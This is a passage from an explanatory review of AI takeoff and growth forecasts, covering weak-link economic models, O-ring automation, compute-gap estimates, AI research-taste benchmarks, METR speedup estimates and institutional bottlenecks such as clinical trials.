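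- **As in past business.** Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend.
- **As in the computer industry.** The gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

The last few tasks determine long-run growth. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. Yet in the slower scenario the two futures look the same for about 75 years, so we couldn't tell in advance which one was coming, even with good economic data.

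Some of the inputs are weakly supported. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". When they halved ChatGPT's estimated rate of automation, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business fell from 3.6 points to 0.1.

A more common objection is that the past may be a poor guide. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the model whose fastest scenario reached 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones allows.

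Jones and Tonetti also assume that ideas come from the same mix of goods as everything else, so automating research and automating the rest of the economy are a single process. This assumption matters more for takeoff than for national income. Their model can't represent a company that automates AI research while people still do most nursing and plumbing. Such a company could improve its AI very quickly even if economic growth barely changed, since a shortage of nurses doesn't delay the next training run.

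### More time for the tasks that are left

Workers can also adapt when a machine takes over part of their job. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job's output as the product of the quality of each task, and assumes that a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines don't do. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

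Suppose a worker has ten hours for five tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the total value is the product of the five qualities. Spending two hours on each gives a total value of 2⁵ = 32. If a machine does one of the tasks at quality 1, half as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 2.5 hours on each of the other four, and the total value rises to 1 × 2.5⁴ ≈ 39. Even a mediocre machine is worth having, because it frees time for the other tasks.

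The same effect makes the last task hard to automate. If machines do four of the tasks, the worker can spend all ten hours on the fifth. A machine would then need quality 10 to replace the worker, five times what it would have needed at the start.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may automate in jumps even when machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating others. In the example, suppose each machine costs 55 units of value. Buying a machine isn't worthwhile until quality reaches about 1.96, when the best choice is to buy two at once. Someone who tracked only how many firms used the machines would see a sudden change.

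The model helps explain why people's work can become more valuable as AI takes over parts of it, but it is a limited guide to AI research. People can't make a training run finish sooner by giving it more attention. The qualities of tasks also may not simply multiply together, just as success rates did not in *APIFlow-Bench*.

### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the length of takeoff, which he measured from partial automation, when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value), to full automation, when it could do all of them. He guessed that full automation would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% point, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. He thought there was about an even chance that takeoff would last less than three years.

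The gap is four factors of ten in effective compute, which would take four years to cross if compute grew tenfold every year. But AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work can help design chips and algorithms, and it attracts investment. If the first factor of ten took a year and each later one took three-quarters as long as the one before, the total would be 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42, or about 2.7 years. In the bottleneck formula, the work that partial automation leaves undone slows progress, but in this example partial automation also shortens the time to full automation.

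The size of the gap is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has measured it. A gap of only 100 times would shorten the time in the example to 1.75 years. The approach also ranks all tasks on a single scale and assumes that enough effective compute will eventually automate every one. If continual learning needs a new idea, more compute might let AI do most of the tasks but not the ones that require months of accumulated experience. The starting point is also hard to identify, because firms reorganise jobs as they adopt AI, which makes the original list of tasks outdated.

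### AI research as a set of skills

Newer forecasts model AI research itself in more detail. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, divides AI progress into three stages in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). AI first automates coding, then automates research taste, and then drives an intelligence explosion. Each stage has its own bottleneck. Once AI writes all the code, for example, progress depends more on which experiments a company chooses to run.

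*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses two milestones on this path. The first, an Automated Coder, is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second, a Superhuman AI Researcher, comes later, when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Neither definition requires AI to have every research skill, since a company might prefer a machine with some weaknesses if it was fast and cheap enough.

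Taste may need to be divided further. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) distinguish strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested tactical taste, and the leading model beat the best human experts. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to testing strategic taste by asking models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other human researchers would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing, and agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of good judgement. But the result is consistent with the trouble Fujimura's agent had in choosing questions.

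Tactical taste also has weaknesses. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Real research often lacks a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

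The recent acceleration also appears in only one of the measures. Models have rapidly become quicker at matching the experts' results, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated what their findings would imply if the same results held at leading laboratories. In the AI Futures Project's model, with its August settings, the chance that improving taste alone could sustain an accelerating loop rises from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skills they did not measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.

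A second calculation, using an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, shows how much unfinished parts matter. In the model, the loop sustains itself only if each gain in capability speeds up research enough to keep later gains coming. With a fully automated laboratory, the loop sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham's team considers plausible for the benefits of better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it sustains itself only in the upper half of that range. It cannot sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

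In November, the AI Futures Project came to expect much faster progress because METR estimated that research at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

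By the bottleneck formula, an overall speedup of 1.7 would require researchers to work about 2.4 times as fast if their work makes up 70% of the total, and about five times as fast if it makes up 51%.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
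| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported gains in researchers' productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the growth in research speedup per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The forecasters also used a newer, simpler model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

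The methods agree fairly well, but several rely on recent data about one company, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts. If the true speedup at Anthropic was 1.3, near the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution was only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors. They also could not say with confidence why their earlier model had been so far off, which makes it harder to judge the revised one. Most of the methods extend a trend, so they would miss a skill that improves more slowly than the rest and becomes the new bottleneck.

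### Slow parts outside the laboratory

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which it changes society. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulations. If discovery took four years and trials took six, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.7 times as fast.

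Kapoor and colleagues ask whether such bottlenecks could be eased by replacing some tests with computer simulations or by changing how regulators work. The bottleneck formula leaves this question out. Institutions can change quickly when they have a strong reason to, but a trial still has to run for five years to check for side effects at that point.

They are also sceptical about how much AI research AI can do. Most tests of automated research use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents, whereas AI reviewers had rated the papers by Fujimura's agent more favourably. These results are evidence against full automation today, but AI could still provide a 1.7-fold speedup by doing only the easily checked parts of the work.

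Slow institutions would delay the benefits of AI more reliably than its dangers. A company needs approval to sell a new drug, but attackers can break into a computer network without waiting for any institution. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may even bring the risks sooner, because damaging one essential link can be enough to do great harm. With an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering, someone could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had automated enough work to make the economy grow much faster.
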